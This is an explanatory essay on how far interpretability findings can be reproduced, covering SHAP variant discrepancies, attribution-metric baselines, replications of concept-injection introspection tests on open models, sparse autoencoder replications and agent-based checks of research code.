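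Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, showed that the order of features can reverse in this way even when a training algorithm's criteria barely favor either tree. Their example has two features and three possible outputs: 2.03, 1 and 2. They chose the proportions of data so that the usual measures of a good first split are nearly equal for both trees. For the 27% of data points where the output is 1, the path-dependent formula gives attributions of −0.49 and −0.25 with one tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 with the other, so the feature that lowers the prediction most depends on the tree. The interventional formula gives −0.40 and −0.35 with both trees.

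This matters to lenders in the United States, who must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. Filom and colleagues, who worked at the financial services company Discover, mention this requirement as a motivation. If two trees are equally good, a random seed may determine which one the lender gets, and therefore which reason the applicant is given. The example is artificial, though, and doesn't show how often this happens with large ensembles of trees trained on real data.

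### A bug, a bad approximation or a different quantity?

Users of SHAP have reported this asymmetry as a bug. In the lending example, the library returns exactly 32.5 and 17.5 for the first tree and 17.5 and 32.5 for the second. Working through the published algorithm by hand gives the same numbers, so the code does what the algorithm specifies. Fast TreeSHAP, a quicker implementation of the path-dependent version, also returns them. Unlike with ROME, someone who reimplements the method from the paper will reproduce the problem.

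The published algorithm does have a fault if it is meant to estimate conditional Shapley values, which Filom and colleagues say was the original aim. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, explain that the algorithm treats the path through a tree as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each step comes from the training examples that reached that point. It doesn't update those probabilities using everything known about the input. In the lending example, knowing that an applicant has savings raises the probability of a job to 80%, but when the tree splits on the job first, the algorithm still uses 50%.

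Amoukou and colleagues measured the resulting error on simulated data with five correlated features, for which they could calculate the true conditional values. They trained a random forest and explained 1,000 new observations. TreeSHAP's relative error, summed over the five features, averaged 3.31, compared with 0.90 for their own estimator, or about 66% and 18% per feature. Relative errors become very large when a true value is close to zero. The two methods differed less in ranking. TreeSHAP correctly identified the three highest and three lowest features 86% of the time, compared with 94% for the new estimator. TreeSHAP worked well when the features were independent.

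The new estimator has some bias of its own because it conditions on the region of the tree that the known values fall in, not on the exact values. It is also slower, taking 64 seconds to explain 1,000 people in a census dataset, while TreeSHAP took about three. Anyone who wants to repeat the simulation will need to correct the paper's formula for the covariance matrix, $\rho J + (\rho - 1)I$, where $J$ is a matrix of ones, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\rho$ is 0.7. This formula would give each feature a variance of 0.4 and each pair a covariance of 0.7, which is impossible. The second term should presumably be $(1 - \rho)I$.

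The algorithm calculates its own quantity exactly, but that quantity is a biased estimate of the conditional Shapley values it was meant to approximate, so the discrepancy isn't a coding error. More data doesn't remove the bias. In the lending example, the proportions were exact and the answer still depended on the order of the questions. Calling the result "the SHAP value" hides the discrepancy, because that name is used for all three versions.

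### Choosing between the versions

A user can switch between the interventional and path-dependent versions without noticing. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) notes that the library uses the interventional version by default whenever the user supplies a background dataset. Without one, as in the bug report, it returns path-dependent values. Two analysts could therefore run the same release of the library on the same model and get different quantities because one left out an optional argument.

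The attribution values then depend on the background dataset. Filom and colleagues note that SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 examples and the original experiments used 200. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so using 1,000 instead of 100 reduces the typical error by a factor of about three. For others to reproduce the values, an analyst needs to publish the background examples, or at least describe how they were drawn.

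Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether the interventional or the conditional version is better depends on the purpose. Suppose the lender's score used only the job, with 100 points for having one, and ignored savings. The applicant with both would score 50 points above average. The interventional version would credit all 50 to the job, while the conditional version would credit 15 of them to savings, because savings help to predict whether someone has a job. In a model that predicted deaths from health survey data, Chen and colleagues found that the conditional version likewise gave credit to body mass index, even though the model didn't use it.

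They tested the two versions on loans and on genes. For loans, they changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. The interventional ranking lowered the risk much more. However, it was almost certain to do better because the model was linear. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the output changes when that feature moves to its average.

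The gene experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40, and counted how many each ranking recovered. The conditional version recovered more because the model had used some genes but not others that were closely correlated with them. A biologist looking for the real causes would want to test both groups. Chen and colleagues also found that using a different kind of model, one that spreads its weights over correlated genes, has some of the same effect without changing the attribution method.

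Their argument is persuasive, but it doesn't justify using the path-dependent version. That version's values can change when the model's outputs don't, so a lender who wants to explain the model shouldn't use them. They also account for only some of the correlations between features, which makes them unsuitable for a biologist who wants those correlations reflected. The main advantages of the path-dependent version are that it is fast and needs no background data.

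Analysts who choose the same version can still differ in how they handle categorical features. Software often turns one feature, such as an applicant's region, into several yes-or-no columns, and people commonly add up the columns' Shapley values to get a value for the region. Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum generally differs from the value the region would receive as a single feature, because splitting a feature changes the number of players in the game. Splitting also changes the other features' values. In one of their examples, the sign of a feature's value depended on the encoding. They solve this by treating the columns as a group that becomes known all at once.

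Finally, an algorithm can have the right target and a valid proof and still return wrong numbers because of rounding errors. Linear TreeShap, a fast way of calculating path-dependent values, is exact in theory. But *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) reports that Linear TreeShap's numerical error can be up to $10^{15}$ times that of a more stable algorithm, because a matrix in the calculation greatly magnifies rounding errors. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so an error that starts in the last digit and grows by this much can affect the first.

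### The baseline used to score attribution methods

If libraries and methods disagree, one could try scoring each explanation against the model and keeping the best. A common metric, Deletion, replaces an explanation's highest-ranked pixels with a baseline value, a few at a time, and measures how quickly the model's score for its answer falls. The faster the score falls, the better the explanation is rated. Deletion's baseline is separate from any baseline used in the attribution method.

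In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with the image classifier ResNet50. They varied only the baseline (the replacement for deleted pixels), using options such as zero, the average, random noise and a blurred or shuffled patch. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline, so someone who wanted a particular method to win could probably find one that favoured it.

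They also proved that this happens even in linear models. When the baseline is zero, integrated gradients and Gradient×Input are among the methods with the best possible Deletion score. When the baseline adds uniform noise to the pixel, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient score best. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Setting them to zero changes the output by 3 and 5, so the second pixel matters more. Adding 0.5 to each changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Integrated gradients ranks pixels by weight times value, which matches the effect of setting them to zero, while the plain gradient ranks them by weight alone, which matches the effect of adding noise.

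A second score, Insertion, starts from an image made entirely of the baseline and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Its rankings changed much less across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations. But Picard and colleagues don't recommend it for this stability, because about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything the model had seen in training. Insertion may mainly measure how quickly a method makes a strange image look normal again.

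No existing baseline both removed information and kept the images realistic. Filling the removed area with a generated background fails if the model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, because the generator will replace snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead optimise an image for each model so that the activations entering its last layer are close to zero. This offered a better trade-off, but two models never share a baseline, so their scores are harder to compare. They also ran every attribution method with one library's default settings, so the rankings may partly reflect those defaults.

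### Tests with known answers

For very simple models, the right attribution can be worked out by hand, so no score is needed. Developers can turn such cases into unit tests, which are small checks that run automatically whenever the code changes. SHAP's documentation includes one such case, a tree that returns 1 if two features are both 1 and returns 0 otherwise. The average output is 0.25, so when both features are 1, the remaining 0.75 is split equally and each feature gets 0.375. The accompanying text contains a slip, "1 - 0.27 = 0.75", but readers can correct it using the program's output on the same page.

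Laberge and Pequignot work through the same function and get ½ for each feature. Both answers are right, because SHAP's example measures from the average output over a dataset, while theirs measures from a single baseline at which the function is 0. A developer who used one of these answers to test the other calculation would see a failure and might change correct code. To choose the right expected answer, the developer needs a clear statement of what the method is supposed to compute.

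A test must also use a case where the likely mistakes change the answer. In SHAP's example, filling in the missing feature from independent data and following the path both give 0.375, so the test can't distinguish the interventional version from the path-dependent one. Checking the sum of the shares doesn't help either, because 32.5 and 17.5 add up to 50, as do 25 and 25. The simplest test that exposes the difference is the pair of lending trees, with correlated features and the questions in both orders. It checks only that the two results match, so it doesn't require a known answer.

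The same is true of integrated gradients:

| Test | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, baseline 0 | lost signs, a missing factor of $x_i - b_i$ | the placement of steps, confusion with Gradient×Input |
| $x^2$ from 0 to 1, four steps | the placement of steps, confusion with Gradient×Input | a program that ignores the user's baseline and always uses 0 |
| $x^2$ from 0.5 to 1, many steps | an ignored baseline | credit given to the wrong feature |

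Laberge and Pequignot instead proved that interventional TreeSHAP returns the correct values. The paper that introduced the algorithm gave no proof. A proof covers every possible tree, not just the one tested, but it applies to the algorithm and doesn't rule out rounding errors or typos in a particular program. Linear TreeShap needed a numerical test, probably on trees too large to work out by hand, because the errors may not build up in small ones. Such a test could compare the fast program with a slow one that follows the definition directly, on the largest trees the slow one can handle.

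Unit tests take little work to write, and a short set might have shown Peter and colleagues which of their two tools computed integrated gradients as defined. But they test the library, not how people use it. An analyst whose copy of SHAP passes every test can still forget to supply a background dataset, or explain the score for the wrong class, and get a plausible-looking chart.

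## Can a finding be checked from a prose description alone?

Anyone can install a library like SHAP and test it, but some of the most discussed findings in interpretability concern models whose weights only the developer holds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several such findings in long papers with figures, prompts and word lists. A reader who doubts one of these findings has to rebuild the method from its description and try it on another model.

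*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude could notice when someone altered its activations. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, reported the change and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In May 2026, an independent researcher repeated the test on Meta's Llama-3.1-405B and got 0 successes in 400 trials.

### How concept injection works

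Lindsey starts by making a vector for a concept such as bread. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and Lindsey records its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for 100 other words leaves whatever is particular to bread. Lindsey describes this in words, and the natural reading in symbols is

$$v_c = h_c - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w=1}^{100} h_w \qquad\qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

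Here $h_c$ is the activation vector for the concept and $h_w$ the one for each baseline word. During the test, Lindsey adds the concept vector $v_c$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the model's activations $h$ at the same layer.

The test is a short conversation. The user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on half the trials. After a fixed reply of "Ok", the user asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before the words "Trial 1" and continues while the model answers.

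Lindsey defines introspective awareness by four criteria. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, which rules out a model that infers its state from its own output, such as by noticing that it keeps writing about bread. Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, so that the model represents having a thought about bread and is not merely more likely to produce the word.

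A transcript cannot show all of this, so the scoring uses different criteria. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades an answer as successful if it is coherent, says that there is an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the concept. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

The 20% rate comes from the best combination of layer and strength. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so 20% is about 10 successes, and the true rate could be from about 11% to 33% from sampling error alone. Picking the best of many combinations also tends to overstate the rate. However, a reworded prompt gave 18% in another 50 trials, so the result is probably not a fluke. The production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

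### What outsiders can copy

The appendix is unusually complete. It includes the conversation word for word, the 50 test words, the 100 baseline words, the four strengths (1, 2, 4 and 8) and the full instructions to the grader. The baseline list contains "Butterflies" twice, which gives that word double weight in the average. The effect is surely tiny, but anyone reimplementing the experiment has to decide whether to keep the duplicate.

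Claude's weights and Anthropic's injection software are not public. Lindsey says only that the best layer is about two-thirds of the way through the model, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how large its models are. Customers can send Claude the same prompts but can't change its activations, so they could repeat only the control condition, in which nothing is injected.

Small details of a prompt's wording can greatly affect the result. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Google's open model Gemma3-27B. They found no false reports when they numbered the trials from 1 to 10, but the label "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples. A prose summary of the prompt would probably have left out the trial number.

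### Zero out of 400

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* describes the independent attempt. The researcher chose Llama because it was the closest public match to a large, commercially trained assistant. No trial met all four scoring criteria, and the model made no false reports in 80 controls. The attempt differed from the original in many ways:

| Choice | Lindsey | Llama attempt |
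|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct |
| Precision | unknown, presumably full | 8-bit weights |
| Injection code | Anthropic's own | vllm-lens, a public tool |
| Concepts | 50 words | "love" and "all caps" |
| Layer | about two-thirds through | 84 of 126, then 70, 90 and 100 |
| Strength | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 5, 10, 12, 15, 18, then a finer grid |
| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

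The researcher stored each weight in 8 bits because that was the only affordable way to fit the model on rented hardware, but doing so may distort the activations. The researcher also had to guess the strengths, because a strength of 2 multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model and the layer.

The two concepts are a more serious problem, because neither is among the 50 words behind the 20% figure. "All caps" comes from the opening examples in Lindsey's paper, and Lindsey calls those examples cherry-picked. Detection rates also vary widely between concepts. Macar and colleagues tried 500 concepts 100 times each in Gemma3-27B. The model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time and never detected 63.

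The 400 trials are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researcher ran only 20 for each combination of concept, strength and prompt version. At low strengths, Llama wrote coherently but did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of gibberish. If the effect appears only in a narrow range between those strengths, very few of the 400 trials tested it. If the true success rate were 5%, 20 trials would produce no successes 36% of the time.

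We would therefore expect about zero successes from Llama if Lindsey's finding were wrong, if Claude had the ability and Llama did not, or if both had it but the 8-bit weights, the new code or the choice of layer hid it. The result doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It does count against the broad claim that any large assistant model will pass this test under roughly these conditions, but Lindsey didn't make that claim.

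The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A commenter on the post suggested that entropy shifts and leaked context might explain it instead. The researcher replied that the decisive test would have to use Claude, and that "only someone at Anthropic could run it".

Outsiders could still rule out some of the possibilities. The most useful step would be to run a positive control, using the same injection code on a model where others have already found the effect. If there were also no effect in Gemma3-27B at the layer and strength that Macar and colleagues used, the code would probably be the cause of the original null result.

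### A different layer of the same model

Two months earlier, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) had reported a positive result on the same Llama model in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They used 821 concepts and eight layers, from 20 to 90. When they injected at layer 30, the model claimed to detect something in 31.7% of coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. Detection fell to 4.3% at layer 70, and correct naming fell to 0.7% at layer 80.

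If both projects number the layers the same way, the failed attempt tested the model only where the effect almost disappears. At a success rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, and none about 6% of the time. The researcher had followed Lindsey's description faithfully, since layer 84 of 126 is exactly two-thirds of the way through. Llama's best layer was apparently about a quarter of the way through, and the researcher could not have learned that from a description of Claude.

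Lederman and Mahowald's 12.9% is not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because they excluded incoherent answers, while Lindsey counted them as failures. If 40 out of 100 answers are coherent and 5 of those name the concept, the rate is 12.5% by Lederman and Mahowald's method and 5% by Lindsey's. Lederman and Mahowald also told their grader, Claude 3 Haiku, to be very lenient and to accept loosely related words, such as "weather" for "lightning".

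They also doubt that detecting an injection and naming it are the same ability. When their other model, Qwen3-235B, named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. When they stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less at later layers. They conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that the injection itself then pushes them towards the right word. A model like this could score zero on Lindsey's test despite detecting every injection, if it always answered "apple".

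Some of Qwen's reports of injected thoughts may come from a tendency to agree with strange claims. In one of the settings where it did best, 29% of its coherent answers also claimed that it felt it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than this, so agreeableness doesn't explain all of the reports, but it makes the raw detection rate hard to interpret.

### Other tests of open models

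Macar and colleagues came closest to repeating Lindsey's measurement, partly because Lindsey was one of them. They used almost the same grading instructions and counted incoherent answers as failures. At the best layer and strength, Gemma3-27B detected 38.2% of injections, whether or not it named the concept. When it detected an injection, it named the concept correctly 47% of the time for rarely detected concepts and 66% for those it detected most reliably. These figures imply that it both detected the injection and named the concept in roughly 18% to 25% of trials, which is close to the rate for Opus.

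This is evidence against the idea that only Anthropic's post-training produces the ability. The write-up of the Llama attempt cites the same study but attributes its results to Anthropic's models, which may be why it doesn't draw this conclusion. Post-training does seem to matter, though. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests. At a lower strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Models may therefore fail the test partly because they tend not to claim that they have thoughts.

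In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking a yes-or-no question. They measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" instead of grading written answers. The probability averaged 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, it rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

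A higher chance of "yes" is a much weaker result than a coherent answer that names the concept. For example, when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the concept. The probability measure can also detect signals that rarely reach the written answer. In Qwen, the signal was strong in the later layers and then faded just before the output.

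The added document doesn't always improve accuracy. In Llama-3.3-70B, it reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. In Qwen, the most accurate of 24 combinations of question and background text used a vague question and meaningless filler text, and reached 84%. Someone who tried only one prompt on one model could easily have reached the opposite conclusion about whether explanations help.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for graders in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* by changing the task. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in the text, or at none, and asked the model to pick the position or answer "none". Gemma-3-12B chose the right position 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. The researchers had first selected the 300 concepts that worked best, so the average for ordinary concepts would probably be lower.

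They also define strength relative to the length of the activations the vector is added to, whereas Macar and colleagues multiply the concept vector directly by the strength. If the activations have length 100 and the concept vector has length 10, a strength of 2 adds a vector of length 200 in the first case and 20 in the second.

| Study | Model | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
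| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | trials with a coherent report, then the right concept | about 20% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama-3.1-405B | coherent answers naming the concept or a related one | 12.9% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | trials with a coherent report, right concept or not | 38.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | average probability of "yes", with the document | 39.9% |
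| Zou and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | injected trials with the right position | 66% |

The last column is not a sound basis for ranking the models. Together, the studies make it likely that several open models respond to injected concepts in ways that a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't fully explain. This makes Lindsey's claim about Claude more plausible, but none of the studies tests it.

### Judging code by its stated purpose

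Prose has an advantage over code because it explains what the measurement is for. In one of Lindsey's trials, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", noticed the odd word and then said it had found an injected thought about amphitheaters. A program that checked only for a positive answer and the right concept would count this as a success, and nothing in its output would look wrong.

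Under Lindsey's definition, this is a failure because the model could have worked out the answer by reading its own words, which the internality criterion excludes. The grader's instructions explicitly reject such cases, and a reader can check that they match the definition. The definition is also a reason to be careful with Lederman and Mahowald's naming rate, since their grader records the order but the rate doesn't depend on it.

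A stated purpose can also help researchers find their own mistakes. Lederman and Mahowald originally compared questions about the model itself with questions about another model. At some layers, the model reported far more injections in itself, which they took as evidence that it had direct access to its own state. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, it rarely reported injections in itself either, and they withdrew the interpretation. The original code had run correctly, but the comparison did not isolate what they had said it would.

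### Rebuilding Anthropic's earlier methods

Outside researchers have had more success reproducing Anthropic's methods than its findings about Claude, because they can apply a method to any open model. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of a one-layer language model into features. Many of the features matched something recognisable, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The paper described the training at length, but Anthropic did not release the model.

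Within weeks, Neel Nanda wrote an open version, trained it on a different one-layer model and also found many interpretable features. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had reported similar results in other small models shortly before Anthropic's paper. The general finding didn't depend on one team's code or model.

Features that almost never activate waste space in the dictionary, and dealing with them was one of the harder parts of the training. Anthropic's team periodically redirected dead features towards inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Nanda used a simpler rule, giving rarely active features new random weights. Many very rare features remained, and Nanda found that nearly all of them responded to almost the same direction in the activations. Someone reimplementing the work who looked only at the interpretable features would have missed this.

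Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs was harder to rebuild. The method replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, which are trained to imitate the MLPs using interpretable features, and traces how those features influence one another on a single prompt. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows features for Texas leading to the answer, Austin.

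In May 2025, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released circuit-tracer, an open library that builds such graphs for models including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They found a similar intermediate step through Texas in Gemma-2-2B. This shows that the method works outside Anthropic and that another model solves the problem in a similar way, but it doesn't confirm the graph for Claude.

It also gives little evidence about whether the paper alone would have been enough. Hanna and Piotrowski were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and members of the original team advised them, so they could ask about anything the paper left unclear, which most readers can't do.

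Two teams working from even a perfect description would not find the same list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. An older type of autoencoder, similar to the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, was more consistent across seeds.

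Suppose a company publishes 100 features from a private model, and an outsider with full access later finds only 30 of them. The company might have done no better by rerunning its own code with a new seed, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the original finding was wrong. The company could train a second autoencoder and publish its overlap with the first, so that outsiders would know how close a match to expect.

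## What can others verify from released code and notebooks?

Findings about small open models are easier to check than findings about Claude, because anyone can download the weights and researchers often release their code. An outsider can run the code and compare the results with those in the paper. But the results may differ for reasons unrelated to the finding, or match even when the finding is wrong.

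### Running the code of 30 projects

The most direct evidence comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), which presented MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code, and tried it on 30 projects. In ten, another agent had tried to repeat published work, such as the IOI circuit. In ten more, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers had written the other ten, including the ROME repository.

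MechEvalAgent uses a checklist of about 20 pass-or-fail items. Some cover coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results. Others cover reproducibility, which means checking whether each block of code runs, whether its computation matches the description, and whether a second attempt gives numbers within 5% of the original. The rest cover whether the finding extends to a new model or a new example. For the second attempt, a fresh session of the model receives the plan and the code but not the final report, so it can't copy the conclusions.

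Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These rates overstate the problems, partly because the researchers ran every evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run. A project also fails one item if it contains duplicated code, and the agent and the human reviewers agreed on that item only 30% to 40% of the time. Another item requires each block to run without errors. The agents that produced the research often hit an error and fixed it a few blocks later, so a notebook could fail this item and still end with a working analysis.

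Other failures were more serious. One human-written repository, for a method of erasing concepts from a model, lacked the code for two sets of experiments in the paper. Another contained a notebook that nobody could open because its file was missing a closing brace.

Three of the authors checked the same projects as MechEvalAgent with the same checklist. One person reviewed each project, taking 2.2 hours on average. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others. It usually took under half an hour for an agent-made project and about an hour for a human one. The reviewers gave its reasons average ratings above 4.7 out of 5. Nobody outside the team made these judgments, and a second reviewer for each project might have caught some of the 51.

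The agent agreed with the humans on more than 80% of items, but a program that passed every item might have done as well. Twenty items on 30 projects make about 600 verdicts, so if each of the 87 failures was one item, that program would have agreed with the humans about 85% of the time. The agent caught 77% of the failures that the humans caught, which is more informative than the overall agreement rate.

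The researchers also tested a version that read only the final report and a version that could read the code but not run it. Agreement fell to about 45% on average, because both versions marked far too many items as failed. An evaluator that can't run a program apparently tends to assume the program doesn't work.

### A score of 0.66 that came back as 0.72

One of the agent-made projects looked for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three of its evaluations. The cause was this line:

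```python
for ex in examples[:20]:
```

The loop scores only the first 20 examples, and the project's report didn't mention this. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and scored the whole dataset. The human reviewer noticed nothing wrong.

Rerunning the original notebook would presumably have given 0.66 again. The discrepancy arose because the agent redid the evaluation from the plan, which is closer to reimplementation than to reproduction. If the score is an ordinary correlation across examples, a value of about 0.7 from 20 examples has a standard error of about 0.12, so a difference of 0.06 could easily be chance.

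Another project studied how models represent uncertainty. The human reviewer criticised it for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason. MechEvalAgent found the reason in the code, which switches models only if the first one fails to load. This is a fairer account, but it also means that rerunning the notebook may not reproduce the original analysis. If the first model loads, the same code will analyse a different network without raising an error.

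Human reviewers found 20 failures that the agent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, for example, the report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 across the full task, but a reviewer saw that the number came from a single translation task. The code had run correctly, but the report described its result incorrectly.

### What a repository leaves out

Even a repository that contains all of the authors' code may not determine the result, which also depends on the libraries, the hardware and the order in which someone ran the code.

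If a script doesn't specify library versions, it runs with whichever versions the user installs. If a newer version lacks a function the script calls, the program crashes and the user knows there is a problem. A changed default setting is worse because the program still runs but gives a different answer.

A Jupyter notebook can show results that its visible code doesn't reproduce. A notebook consists of blocks of code, called cells, with each cell's output saved below it. The author can run the cells in any order, and variables stay in memory until the session ends. Suppose a researcher cuts a list of prompts to 20 while fixing a bug, runs the analysis, and then deletes the line that cut the list. The saved chart comes from 20 prompts, but the visible code uses all of them, so a reader who runs the notebook from top to bottom will get a different chart.

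Two older studies measured how often notebooks rerun, although neither was about interpretability. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (*A Large-Scale Study About Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, 2019) collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub. Of those they tried to execute, 24% finished without an error and 4% reproduced the saved results. Samuel and Mietchen (*Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, 2024) managed to install the declared libraries for 10,388 notebooks. Of these, 1,203 ran to the end and 879 (about 8% of the 10,388) gave identical results. Both studies ran the notebooks automatically, so they counted failures that a person or a current coding agent could have repaired in minutes.

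Numerical precision matters when a result depends on a small difference. Many researchers load models in bfloat16, a format that saves memory by keeping only about eight binary digits of each number. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. If the logits for "Mary" and "John" are 20.05 and 20.00, both become 20, and the logit difference falls from 0.05 to zero. An error of this size would hardly change an average over many prompts, but it could change which of two edges with nearly equal scores is included in a circuit.

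The steps that load a model can have larger effects. TransformerLens, a library that many circuit researchers use, puts a start token in front of every prompt by default. Its documentation tests this on an IOI sentence that begins with the correct answer, "Claire". GPT-2 small's logit difference is about 6.8 with the start token and about 2.8 without it. This is probably because models process the first token unusually, and without a start token, the first token is the name the model has to copy. The start token can also reverse a conclusion. The newer models that survived the destructive ROME edits no longer did when Yang and colleagues removed the start token.

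Start tokens also affect attention charts. Many heads put most of their attention on the start token on inputs where they have no other function. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) therefore leaves it out and rescales the remaining weights. If a head puts 0.90 of its attention on the start token, 0.06 on "Mary" and 0.04 on "John", the rescaled weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who sees only the rescaled weights might think the head attends strongly to "Mary".

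TransformerLens also rewrites some of the weights. Before each layer, a transformer standardises the vector it has computed, multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. The layer then multiplies the result by its own weights $W$. The library folds the scale and the shift into the layer:

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,\hat{x} + W\beta$$

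Here $\hat{x}$ is the standardised vector, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The two sides are equal, so folding doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can change the result of an ablation. For example, with single numbers $W = 2$, $\gamma = 3$, $\beta = 1$ and $\hat{x} = 2$, the left side gives 2 × 7 = 14 and the right side gives 6 × 2 + 2 = 14. If a researcher sets the value that enters the layer to zero, the layer outputs 0 in the original model but 2 in the folded model, because folding moved the shift into the layer. Two people could therefore follow the instruction "zero-ablate the layer's input" exactly and get different results because they loaded the model differently.

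### Does rerunning the code find the mistakes?

Joseph Miller, first author of the faithfulness tests on the IOI circuit, argues that repeating researchers' results perfectly is usually straightforward if they release their code. Miller says that reimplementing someone else's experiment exactly is less common but much more useful, because whoever does so is far more likely to notice bugs and poor design choices. In Miller's experience, many AI safety papers have important flaws of this kind that mostly go unnoticed.

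The acronym project and ROME both support this argument. Rerunning ROME's code would have reproduced the same faulty updates every time. An older example from outside AI is *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994), in which Hatton and Roberts compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, using the same data and settings for each. Different companies had written the packages to perform the same calculations, but by the end of processing the outputs agreed to only about one significant figure. A company would not have seen this discrepancy by rerunning only its own program.

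Miller also explains that people rarely do this work because fully understanding another team's experiment takes a long time and earns little credit. Miller did it mainly as part of building a software library. Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5% of them, but few researchers have the patience for a project of that size.

Rerunning published work does not look easy across AI safety research as a whole. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a team of full-time replicators, says that nobody had systematically checked the field's empirical papers. Second Look Research, which replicates AI safety work, ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026 to check such papers. Its fellows found incomplete code, parameters that differed from those in the paper, and projects that had never released any code.

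Once the fellows had a working version, they could often test a newer model with a single command. Second Look Research reports that many of its most interesting results came from this. For example, Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning gave similar results with GPT-5.5, which is much more capable than the models in the original paper. The organisation expects a rerun on a new model to cost between $0 and $5,000, depending on the paper. Writing up the results sometimes took longer than the programming.

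### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could do much of the replication work that researchers don't have time for. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workflow in which an agent must rebuild a method from a paper's text without using the authors' code. The workflow splits the paper into targets and stores the evidence for each in files. This should let a human check a single claim without reading everything the agent did.

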